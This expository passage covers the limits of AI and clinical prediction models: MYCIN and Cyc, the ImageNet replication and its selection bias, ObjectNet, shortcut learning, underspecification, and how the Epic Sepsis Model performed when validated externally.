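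Those trials never took place. By late 1978, before the evaluation appeared in print, active research on MYCIN had stopped. Its builders explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that two of their infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to get, and the team wanted to work on newer designs. They could still have tested MYCIN on the wards with little extra effort, but they decided against it because they expected doctors to reject it. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of typed questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour.

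Within five years the rules were also badly out of date, because new antibiotics had changed the best treatment for several common infections. This was a concept shift, meaning that the same patient would now need a different prescription.

The same group began its next program, ONCOCIN, by studying how a cancer clinic worked. ONCOCIN helped doctors manage chemotherapy and replaced a paper form that they already had to fill in. Doctors needed five to seven minutes at the terminal, and the clinic began limited use of the program in May 1981.

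### Lenat's diagnosis and Cyc

MYCIN, an early expert system, gave good advice on meningitis but not on cholera. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that if a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the gut, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of cholera first. McCarthy thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense and usually could not detect when a problem was beyond their limits.

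Douglas Lenat set out to give programs the common sense they lacked. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, observe that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, but expert systems have no general knowledge to use. Their example is a medical rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the answer is yes, the program should conclude that the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to readers because they know what doctors, patients and questions are. The program has only the symbols, so its programmer might as well have written "if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, then conclude F002(B, C)". When the rule gives a wrong diagnosis, for example because a patient lied about using drugs, someone has to add an exception by hand.

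In Cyc, the person entering the medical rule would have to connect its terms to a large store of general knowledge. Asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of communication and also involves memory. The store contains conditions for each of these, including that communication works only if the listener understands the speaker and the speaker wants to communicate, and that remembering works only if the memory is accurate. By negating the conditions, Cyc could list ways for the interview to go wrong, so nobody would have to think of them while writing the rule. The patient may have misunderstood the question, been unwilling to tell the truth or misremembered, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

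But someone would have to enter the general conditions. Lenat and colleagues accepted that they would need to encode all the world's knowledge "down to some level of detail". They also admitted that there could always be another level of exceptions, such as a deaf patient or a noisy room. Smith's refrigerator contract had the same difficulty.

In 1985, Cyc's developers expected to build its store of everyday knowledge over the coming decade. Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, argued that the project might finish in another five years. It was still going three decades later, when Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertised 35 years of work and tens of millions of rules. An article in Cognitive World gives a lower figure of 15 million items, such as the principle that someone who owns a thing owns all its parts. Cyc did find practical uses, including at the Cleveland Clinic,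 where it helped researchers query patient records in English. But the number of rules measures how much people typed in, not how often an expert system using Cyc would avoid a mistake like the one with cholera. Large language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

### The ant, the tree and the dishwasher

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, offered a way to think about such programs in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant crossing a beach follows a winding path that would be hard to describe. Yet the ant may only be heading home and going round obstacles, in which case the path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon thought much of the complexity in human behaviour might come from the environment too.

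SHRDLU answered "why?" questions by reading back a list of goals. Its answers sound like self-knowledge, which is a good reason to be careful about inferring ability from behaviour. But a simple program is not necessarily brittle, because a simple mechanism can cope with a wide range of settings. The ant in Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* gets home across a beach by following a simple rule, and the same rule would work on many other beaches.

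In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that early success had usually given way to unexpected difficulty. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Other researchers defined progress as any movement towards the final goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He applied the same point to a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary, as SHRDLU later did with blocks. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the "first step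 fallacy".

Seymour Papert, who later supervised Winograd's thesis, wrote a mocking reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He singled out the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

Dreyfus was right that an early success doesn't guarantee a later one, but his tree analogy is a poor guide to which methods will stall. He thought that chess needed a global sense of the board as well as the "counting out" of possible moves. In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by counting out an enormous number of moves. Floridi (2016) used the analogy again in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. In one of his examples, a program was asked what was too small in the sentence "The car could not fit in the parking space because it was too small",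 and it replied without answering. Language models now routinely answer such questions. It is debatable whether they extend the earlier methods, since they learn from text instead of using handwritten rules, but the failure Floridi described was not a permanent limit on computers.

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers did the hard part of a problem themselves when they chose which facts to give a program. They would describe a chair as something a person can sit or stand on and leave out almost everything else, so a program working out how to reach some bananas had only a few facts to search. The criticism applies to SHRDLU, which was given a list of objects instead of having to see them, and to MYCIN, which relied on a doctor to decide that a mark on the skin was a relevant rash. But a tool can be useful even if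 it does only part of a job. The specialists in the MYCIN study also worked from someone else's summary, and choosing drugs still required skill.

In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) uses the term *enveloping* for fitting surroundings to a machine. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher is a robot that comes with its envelope. It sprays hot water inside a closed box, so it doesn't need to recognise a plate or hold a glass. The owner does the rest, loading the racks and keeping wooden spoons out. Car factories are similarly built around their robots. A driverless car's operational design domain, the stated roads and weather in which it is meant to drive itself, is a modern example of a restricted setting.

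Floridi warns that people may end up adjusting to their machines. MYCIN would have required roughly this of doctors, who would have had to copy laboratory results from one computer to another. Its builders had prepared a setting in which it could make medical decisions, but not one in which it could be used on a hospital ward.

### People also rely on prepared settings

People would do badly on this kind of test too, since drivers need roads and signs, engineers need standard units, and hospitals need written records. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a navigation team on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and another drew them as lines on a chart. No one person did the whole calculation, and the chart and instruments did much of it. In "The Extended Mind" (1998),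 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further, arguing that when a man with memory loss relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum, the notebook is part of his memory.

SHRDLU needed its list of blocks, and MYCIN needed typed answers. That dependence does not by itself show that the programs had no real ability, since the navigators also depended on a prepared setting and their ability was real. But the evidence for the programs' success covers only settings where someone supplies the list or the answers.

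People and programs respond differently when part of their usual setting is missing. The ship that Hutchins studied lost its gyrocompass during one entry into harbour. The crew had to correct each bearing by hand, and they made mistakes and got in each other's way. But they kept plotting positions, and in time they settled on a new way to divide the arithmetic. They could tell that their performance had got worse, and they repaired the procedure themselves. To a small extent, SHRDLU could also detect a problem. When a user typed a word that was not in its dictionary, it stopped at once and printed a message naming the word. In McCarthy's cholera example, MYCIN would have given its usual kind of advice without indicating that the case was outside its competence.

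A program that can't tell when a case is outside its domain can still be safe if someone else checks. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that before people can "envelop" an AI system, or confine it to a setting where it works safely, they need to know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. MYCIN had rules instead of training data, but its boundaries were easy to state: blood infections and meningitis. A hospital that kept to them could have used its advice on meningitis and sent a patient with cholera straight to a doctor.

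## Image classifiers tested on new photographs

People could state MYCIN's limits in one line because they had written its rules. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs, and nobody can tell its limits by inspecting it, so researchers have to find them by testing. For most of the 2010s the main test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web sorted into 1,000 categories such as "goldfish" and "throne". A team trained its classifier on one part of the collection and reported its accuracy on another part of 50,000 images. By 2018 the best classifiers ranked the right category first for about 83% of those images.

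In 2019 two research groups checked how far image classifiers' accuracy on the original test carried over to new photographs. A group at Berkeley repeated the procedure used to create that test, and a group led from MIT asked people to photograph household objects in unusual positions and places.

### A second ImageNet

By then, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same images for almost ten years. They had kept the design choices that raised the score on those particular pictures, so the classifiers might have become fitted to the pictures rather than better at recognising objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a fresh test to find out:

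1. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, for pictures uploaded at around the same time.
2. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 pictures and click on every one that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*. The grids included some of the old ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure those too.
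3. For each category, they picked ten new pictures whose selection frequencies had the same spread as the old ones. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures fell between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones.
4. They looked through the result for wrong labels and removed them. The finished set had 10,000 pictures.

Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed.

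| Classifier | Old test | New test | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 Large (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 (2014) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about one point either way. Fitting to the old pictures was a more serious suspect. If that were the cause, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, since they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. They actually lost slightly less. Across all the classifiers, the two scores roughly followed the line

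new = 1.11 × old − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one.

Recht and colleagues couldn't identify the remaining difference between the two sets of pictures, but they showed that small changes in how pictures were selected could change the scores. From the same pool, they built another test with the ten pictures in each category that workers had selected most often, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they instead used pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower than on the original. On the matched set, it was 11.8 points lower. They had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet switching between sets could change the scores by more than the gap between the worst and best networks since AlexNet.

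### Why the new pictures were harder

Recht and colleagues intended the matched pictures to be as easy to label as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matched pictures were harder to label because of how step 3 used its measurements.

They explain the bias with coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and someone wants to pick matching coins from a pile of fair ones. The person flips every fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads each time. Out of 10,240 fair coins, about ten will pass. These ten have the same record as the rigged coins, but they are fair, so about half of their next flips will be tails.

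A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would click on it. Ten workers give only a rough estimate. Pictures straight from a Flickr search tend to have low true frequencies because many don't clearly show the object. ImageNet's creators had already removed most such pictures, so its pictures tend to have high ones. If a picture from each source has a measured frequency of 0.75, the Flickr picture's measurement probably came out high by chance, and its true frequency is likely to be lower. The ImageNet picture's measurement more likely came out low, and its true frequency is likely to be higher. Matching pictures by measured frequency therefore tends to replace easier pictures with harder ones. These differences add up over a whole test set, even though no individual measurement is biased.

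Engstrom and colleagues also give a simplified model in which the size of the bias is easy to calculate. Let the true frequencies of Flickr pictures follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and let those of ImageNet pictures follow Beta(α + 1, β), which leans towards higher values. If n workers rate each picture, the "matched" set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) × (ImageNet's) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (Flickr's).

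With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the set behaves as if 29% of its images were unfiltered Flickr images. Forty workers would reduce that share to 9%, but no finite number of workers would reduce it to zero.

The researchers then had 40 new workers rate each picture in the new set and in a sample of the old one. The old pictures had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. In the original experiment, the new pictures' average had been two percentage points higher than the old pictures'.

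Finally, they estimated how the classifiers would have scored on new pictures that were as easy to label as the old ones. Reweighting the new pictures using the 40 ratings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty ratings still contain noise, so this figure has a weaker form of the same bias. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced the drop further, to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 of the original 11.7 points therefore came from pictures that people also found less clear.

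The correction also weakens the evidence against overfitting. After Engstrom and colleagues applied it, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.01 points on the new one, plus or minus 0.09, so newer classifiers no longer clearly lost less than older ones. They didn't show the larger losses that overfitting would predict, either. The cause of the remaining 3.6-point drop is unsettled. Some of it may come from the same bias, because some workers click more readily than others and the correction's model leaves this out.

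The classifiers misclassified more of the new photographs mostly because the new test was harder. The 12-point drop in the original result therefore overstates how much accuracy they would lose on equivalent photographs.

### ObjectNet

People who share photographs online usually show objects in their normal places and from their normal angles. As *Objaverse* (2022) points out, few would photograph a television from the floor behind it. A new test set drawn from Flickr will therefore also contain mostly ordinary settings and angles, however carefully researchers match it to the original.

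For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints of objects. They hired 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph things in their own homes with a phone app. For each picture, the app specified an object, a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations chosen at random, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animated box with labelled faces showed the position, and the worker lined the object up with it on the screen. For nearly all the objects, the app showed no example picture, because that would have nudged workers towards items that looked like the example.

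The workers sent in 95,824 images, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Almost a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen, from workers who didn't have the object. The final set covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. Barbu and colleagues prohibited training on the images and added a one-pixel red border to each, so that other researchers could spot copies that had leaked into training data.

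The ObjectNet researchers tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The newer classifiers did better on both tests, but the gap stayed large. Training classifiers on some of ObjectNet's own images helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the images were difficult because of the objects' varied positions and settings, not because they were phone pictures taken indoors.

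In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that ObjectNet pictures often contain several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures usually show one. He drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 images from the shared categories and ran six classifiers on the boxes alone. This recovered 10 to 15 points of the published loss in accuracy. Compared with whole images run through his own code, the gain was 20 to 30 points, and larger for some objects, such as bananas, where accuracy rose from about 27% to 70%. But even on generous assumptions he found a remaining gap of at least 15 points, and a later version of the analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), also found that models did much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

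Clutter may not explain all the points recovered by cropping. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and many of the backgrounds as fairly plain, and Borji says he didn't measure the difference in clutter. Cropping also removes most of the room, which partly undoes the test's deliberate variation in backgrounds. The ImageNet scores used for comparison came from uncropped pictures.

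Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise, but in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, people named about 95% of the objects. Later tests that changed only the object's position also found weaknesses in the classifiers. *Objaverse* describes a test that rendered each of many 3D models from twelve random angles against a plain background, and the classifiers' answers depended heavily on the angle. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised nearly all the objects, while the best vision-only network scored 82%. Most models that combined images with language also did worse than people, though Google's Gemini was an exception.

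### Cows on beaches

Image classifiers use backgrounds because they often help predict what is in a photograph. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a well-known example. A commercial image-labelling service recognised a cow in a pasture, but its top labels for a cow on a beach described the water and the shore and left out the cow. If nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, green pixels predict "cow" almost as well as horns do, so a classifier can learn to rely on either.

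The green pixels are then a shortcut, like the grass and sofas that could separate dogs from cats. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), explain why ordinary testing misses this problem. A standard test uses new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. This exposes a classifier that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on grass to recognise cows, because the test cows stand on grass too. That classifier fails only when the cows are somewhere else. Researchers have found the same problem in models that analyse medical images.

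*PeRFception* (2022) used a program that shows which parts of a picture influenced a classifier's answer. For a classifier trained on photographs of everyday objects, the influential parts of many outdoor scenes were in the background. A classifier trained on versions of the pictures with altered backgrounds relied on the object instead. Altering the background half the time raised accuracy, but altering it every time did not. Backgrounds carry real information that people use too, since a small grey shape on a desk is more likely to be a computer mouse than an animal.

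### Equal scores, different rules

A team at Google led by Alexander D'Amour described a more general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). *Underspecification* means that the training data and the test score together don't determine which rule a model learns. Many rules fit equally well, and which one the model learns may depend on chance.

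A toy classifier for dogs and cats shows how. Give it two features, both of which are +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". One comes from the shape of the ears, e, and the other from the background, b, where grass counts as +1 and a sofa as −1. The classifier computes

score = w₁e + w₂b

and answers "dog" if the score is positive. In the training data every dog stands on grass and every cat lies on a sofa, so e always equals b and the score is (w₁ + w₂)e. Only the sum of the weights matters. A classifier with weights 0.9 and 0.1 will give exactly the same scores as one with weights 0.1 and 0.9, on the training pictures and on any test from the same source. Now show them a dog on a sofa, where e = 1 and b = −1. The classifier that relies mainly on ears computes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and answers "dog". The classifier that relies mainly on the background computes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and answers "cat".

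D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in full-sized models. They trained an image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored nearly the same on the ImageNet test, but their scores on distorted versions of the pictures varied much more. A developer who ran only the standard test would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

### Accuracy on the line

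A classifier's score on the original ImageNet test predicted its score on the new photographs surprisingly well, given how much classifiers with equal scores can differ. Miller and colleagues (2021) called this pattern "accuracy on the line" and found it in many other pairs of datasets. The original score was a much poorer guide in some cases, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

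Once there is a line, researchers can ask whether a classifier does better than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues (2020) named the difference *effective robustness*. The formula from Recht and colleagues gives an example, with one invented classifier added:

| Classifier | Old test | New test predicted by the line | Actual new test | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | +0.4 |
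| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% | +0.3 |
| Invented classifier | 76.0% | 64.2% | 70.0% | +5.8 |

The invented classifier loses only 6 points on the new pictures, far fewer than its old score would suggest, but PNASNet still labels more of them correctly. PNASNet is therefore the better choice if the only goal is to label those pictures. The invented classifier is more useful to anyone looking for training methods that cope with change.

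The measure depends on fitting the line correctly, and a straight line probably fits low scores badly. The one Recht and colleagues drew predicts 0% on the new pictures for a classifier that scores 18% on the old ones. The oldest method they tested scored 35.1% on the old pictures and 24.1% on the new ones, where the line predicts 18.8%. That gap would make the method almost as robust as the invented classifier, but it more likely reflects the line's poor fit. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by first converting each accuracy to a probit scale, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%.

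They also offer a simple model of why a line appears at all. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures in a test follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a right answer rises with skill minus difficulty in the same bell-shaped way, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test with the same spread has a higher μ, which lowers the quantity in brackets by the same amount for every classifier. All of them score worse and their order stays the same. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation, but it fits well with the later finding that their new pictures were mostly just harder.

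### CLIP and the role of training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line on several of these tests, including ObjectNet. OpenAI trained it to match hundreds of millions of pictures from the web with their accompanying text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each category and picks the best match. It needs no labelled pictures from ImageNet to do this.

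CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it wasn't obvious which of them had helped. Fang and colleagues (2022) changed these one at a time and found that the gain came mainly from more varied training pictures. Learning from text contributed little by itself.

But varied training data can raise a score in two ways. CLIP may have learned what a cow looks like in any setting, or the web may already contain plenty of cows on beaches, which would make the test easier. Two studies led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan investigated this with LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. In 2023 his group removed the pictures that most resembled those in the tests and trained CLIP again. Scores fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close copies were not the main reason for CLIP's success. In 2024 the group sorted the pictures by style and trained CLIP on photographs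 alone. It then did considerably worse on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects, so a good part of CLIP's usual performance on drawings apparently comes from having been trained on drawings.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The tests have become less useful for measuring how models handle unfamiliar images as training collections have grown. For years the usual test on distorted pictures was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, snow and similar effects to ImageNet photographs. These effects were new to a model trained only on clean pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with the same defects in LAION, a collection of web images, so a model trained on the web has already been trained on similar ones.

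They designed six stranger distortions, each at five strengths, and applied them to ImageNet pictures in 16 broad categories. They tested 58 vision models on these pictures, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of them. Nineteen students in a dark room also saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. To check that the distorted pictures still held enough information to be classified, they trained one strong model further on the same six distortions. The table shows that model's accuracy before and after this training, and compares the best model with the best student.

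| Distortion | Before | After | Best model compared with best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace each part | 45.2% | 80.6% | About equal |
| Vertical lines: bent vertical strokes replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% | About equal, with people ahead at full strength |
| Glitched: strips and colours shift out of place | 69.8% | 96.8% | About equal |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares change in brightness | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |
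| Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the image | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
| Stickers: patches of other pictures cover the image | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |

A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on tests of this kind. Li and colleagues call the change a paradigm shift. Although the students worked under time pressure and the comparison uses the best model for each distortion, the result shows that image models can do well on at least some pictures unlike those in their training data.

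Models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. The model in the table got 99.8% on the undistorted photographs and 24.6% on the ones with stickers, and extra training recovered more than half of the loss. Models and people also made different mistakes. Their agreement scored between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels. The LAION-C results can't rule this out, because the test uses distorted versions of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the original showed a boat on water, so does the version with stickers, and the water may be the easiest part to recognise. LAION-C therefore doesn't test how well models recognise objects in unusual settings, as ObjectNet does.

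Biologists who use these models have reported less encouraging results. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article in PLOS Biology, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that nearly all current measures of how well a model will transfer are severely misleading unless its use is tightly constrained. One of their examples is a classifier for camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. It was trained on more than 3 million pictures from 18 American studies and reached about 97% accuracy on pictures from those studies, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other collections from the same region. In another example, the models that scored best on standard measures of pose in bird flocks were not the most accurate when researchers checked them by hand.

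The article collects earlier studies and reports no new experiments. The 36% figure is the worst result, and the camera-trap study dates from 2020, before CLIP. The bird study is more troubling in one respect, because it suggests that the model with the best standard score may not be the best model. When Recht and colleagues collected new pictures, the classifier that had ranked first fell to third, but its score of 72.2% matched the new leader's to one decimal place. Whether a ranking carries over seems to depend on the task, so the ImageNet result is weak support for trusting rankings on other tasks.

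O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions in which they expect a score to hold. They also recommend online preview tools, which let an ecologist run a model on a few of their own labelled pictures before relying on it. Fifty randomly chosen pictures would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 36% from one of 97%, because a model with a true accuracy of 36% would score within about 13 points of that figure 19 times out of 20. The pictures do have to come from the cameras and seasons in which the model will be used, since 50 pictures taken in July would not show how well it recognises a deer in snow.

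## A sepsis alarm and an eye-screening system in real clinics

When a hospital buys a prediction model, the developer's accuracy figures come from other patients, and the hospital needs to know how well the model will work on its own patients. *External validation* means testing a model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers had adequately tested it this way.

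Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to miss. Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. The company built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold.

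### The test at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 5 and 2, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

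Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan researchers got 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, and the published totals at that threshold work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors gave antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it did flag, so the hospital would have had to investigate about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

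Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. According to Epic, they had chosen a low threshold that suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic also said that those 183 patients might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

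The threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 1,709 cases. The choice of threshold also does not explain the low AUC, which compares the scores themselves and does not depend on where the threshold is set.

Different definitions of sepsis explain more of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those used by federal health agencies.

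### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

Epic's definition caused another problem because the model also used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, so the model can appear to predict sepsis when it is only reflecting the doctor's suspicion. This shortcut, which researchers call label leakage, is like recognizing a cow by the grass behind it.

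In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of its later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
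| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before both the criteria and the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Using only scores from before that order, the model performed slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may be because fewer test results are available early in a stay. But a warning is most useful before the doctor has noticed anything, and the model was almost no help then. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

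The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's other prediction tools also had lower and more variable AUCs in outside tests than in Epic's own.

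### Why alarms for rare diseases are mostly false

Even a model that works equally well everywhere will give more false alarms where the disease is rarer. Fever as a sign of flu, the earlier example of label shift, works like a test with 80% sensitivity (it detects 80% of people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who are well). The table shows the alarms when two hospitals each give such a test to 1,000 patients.

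| | 20% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of the ill) | 160 | 16 |
| Well patients | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of the well) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 160/240 = 67% | 16/114 = 14% |

Doctors call the bottom line the positive predictive value. If p is the share of patients who are ill, it equals

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

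A nurse in the second hospital would find that six alarms in seven were false, and might reasonably start to ignore them.

A developer's positive predictive value therefore applies only to hospitals where the disease is about as common as it was in the developer's data. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, because it always compares one ill patient with one well patient. A lower rate of sepsis at Michigan could not, alone, explain the low AUC there.

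### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first adapted it to its own patients. To compare the four fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

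| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The original model's AUC at the same four sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model did better at every site and every threshold. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor showed any suspicion of sepsis, so the leakage seems to be much reduced.

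In the table, MetroHealth has the highest specificity, but a smaller share of its alarms was correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate, about 51% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct according to the formula, instead of 20%. The thresholds also differ, so a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

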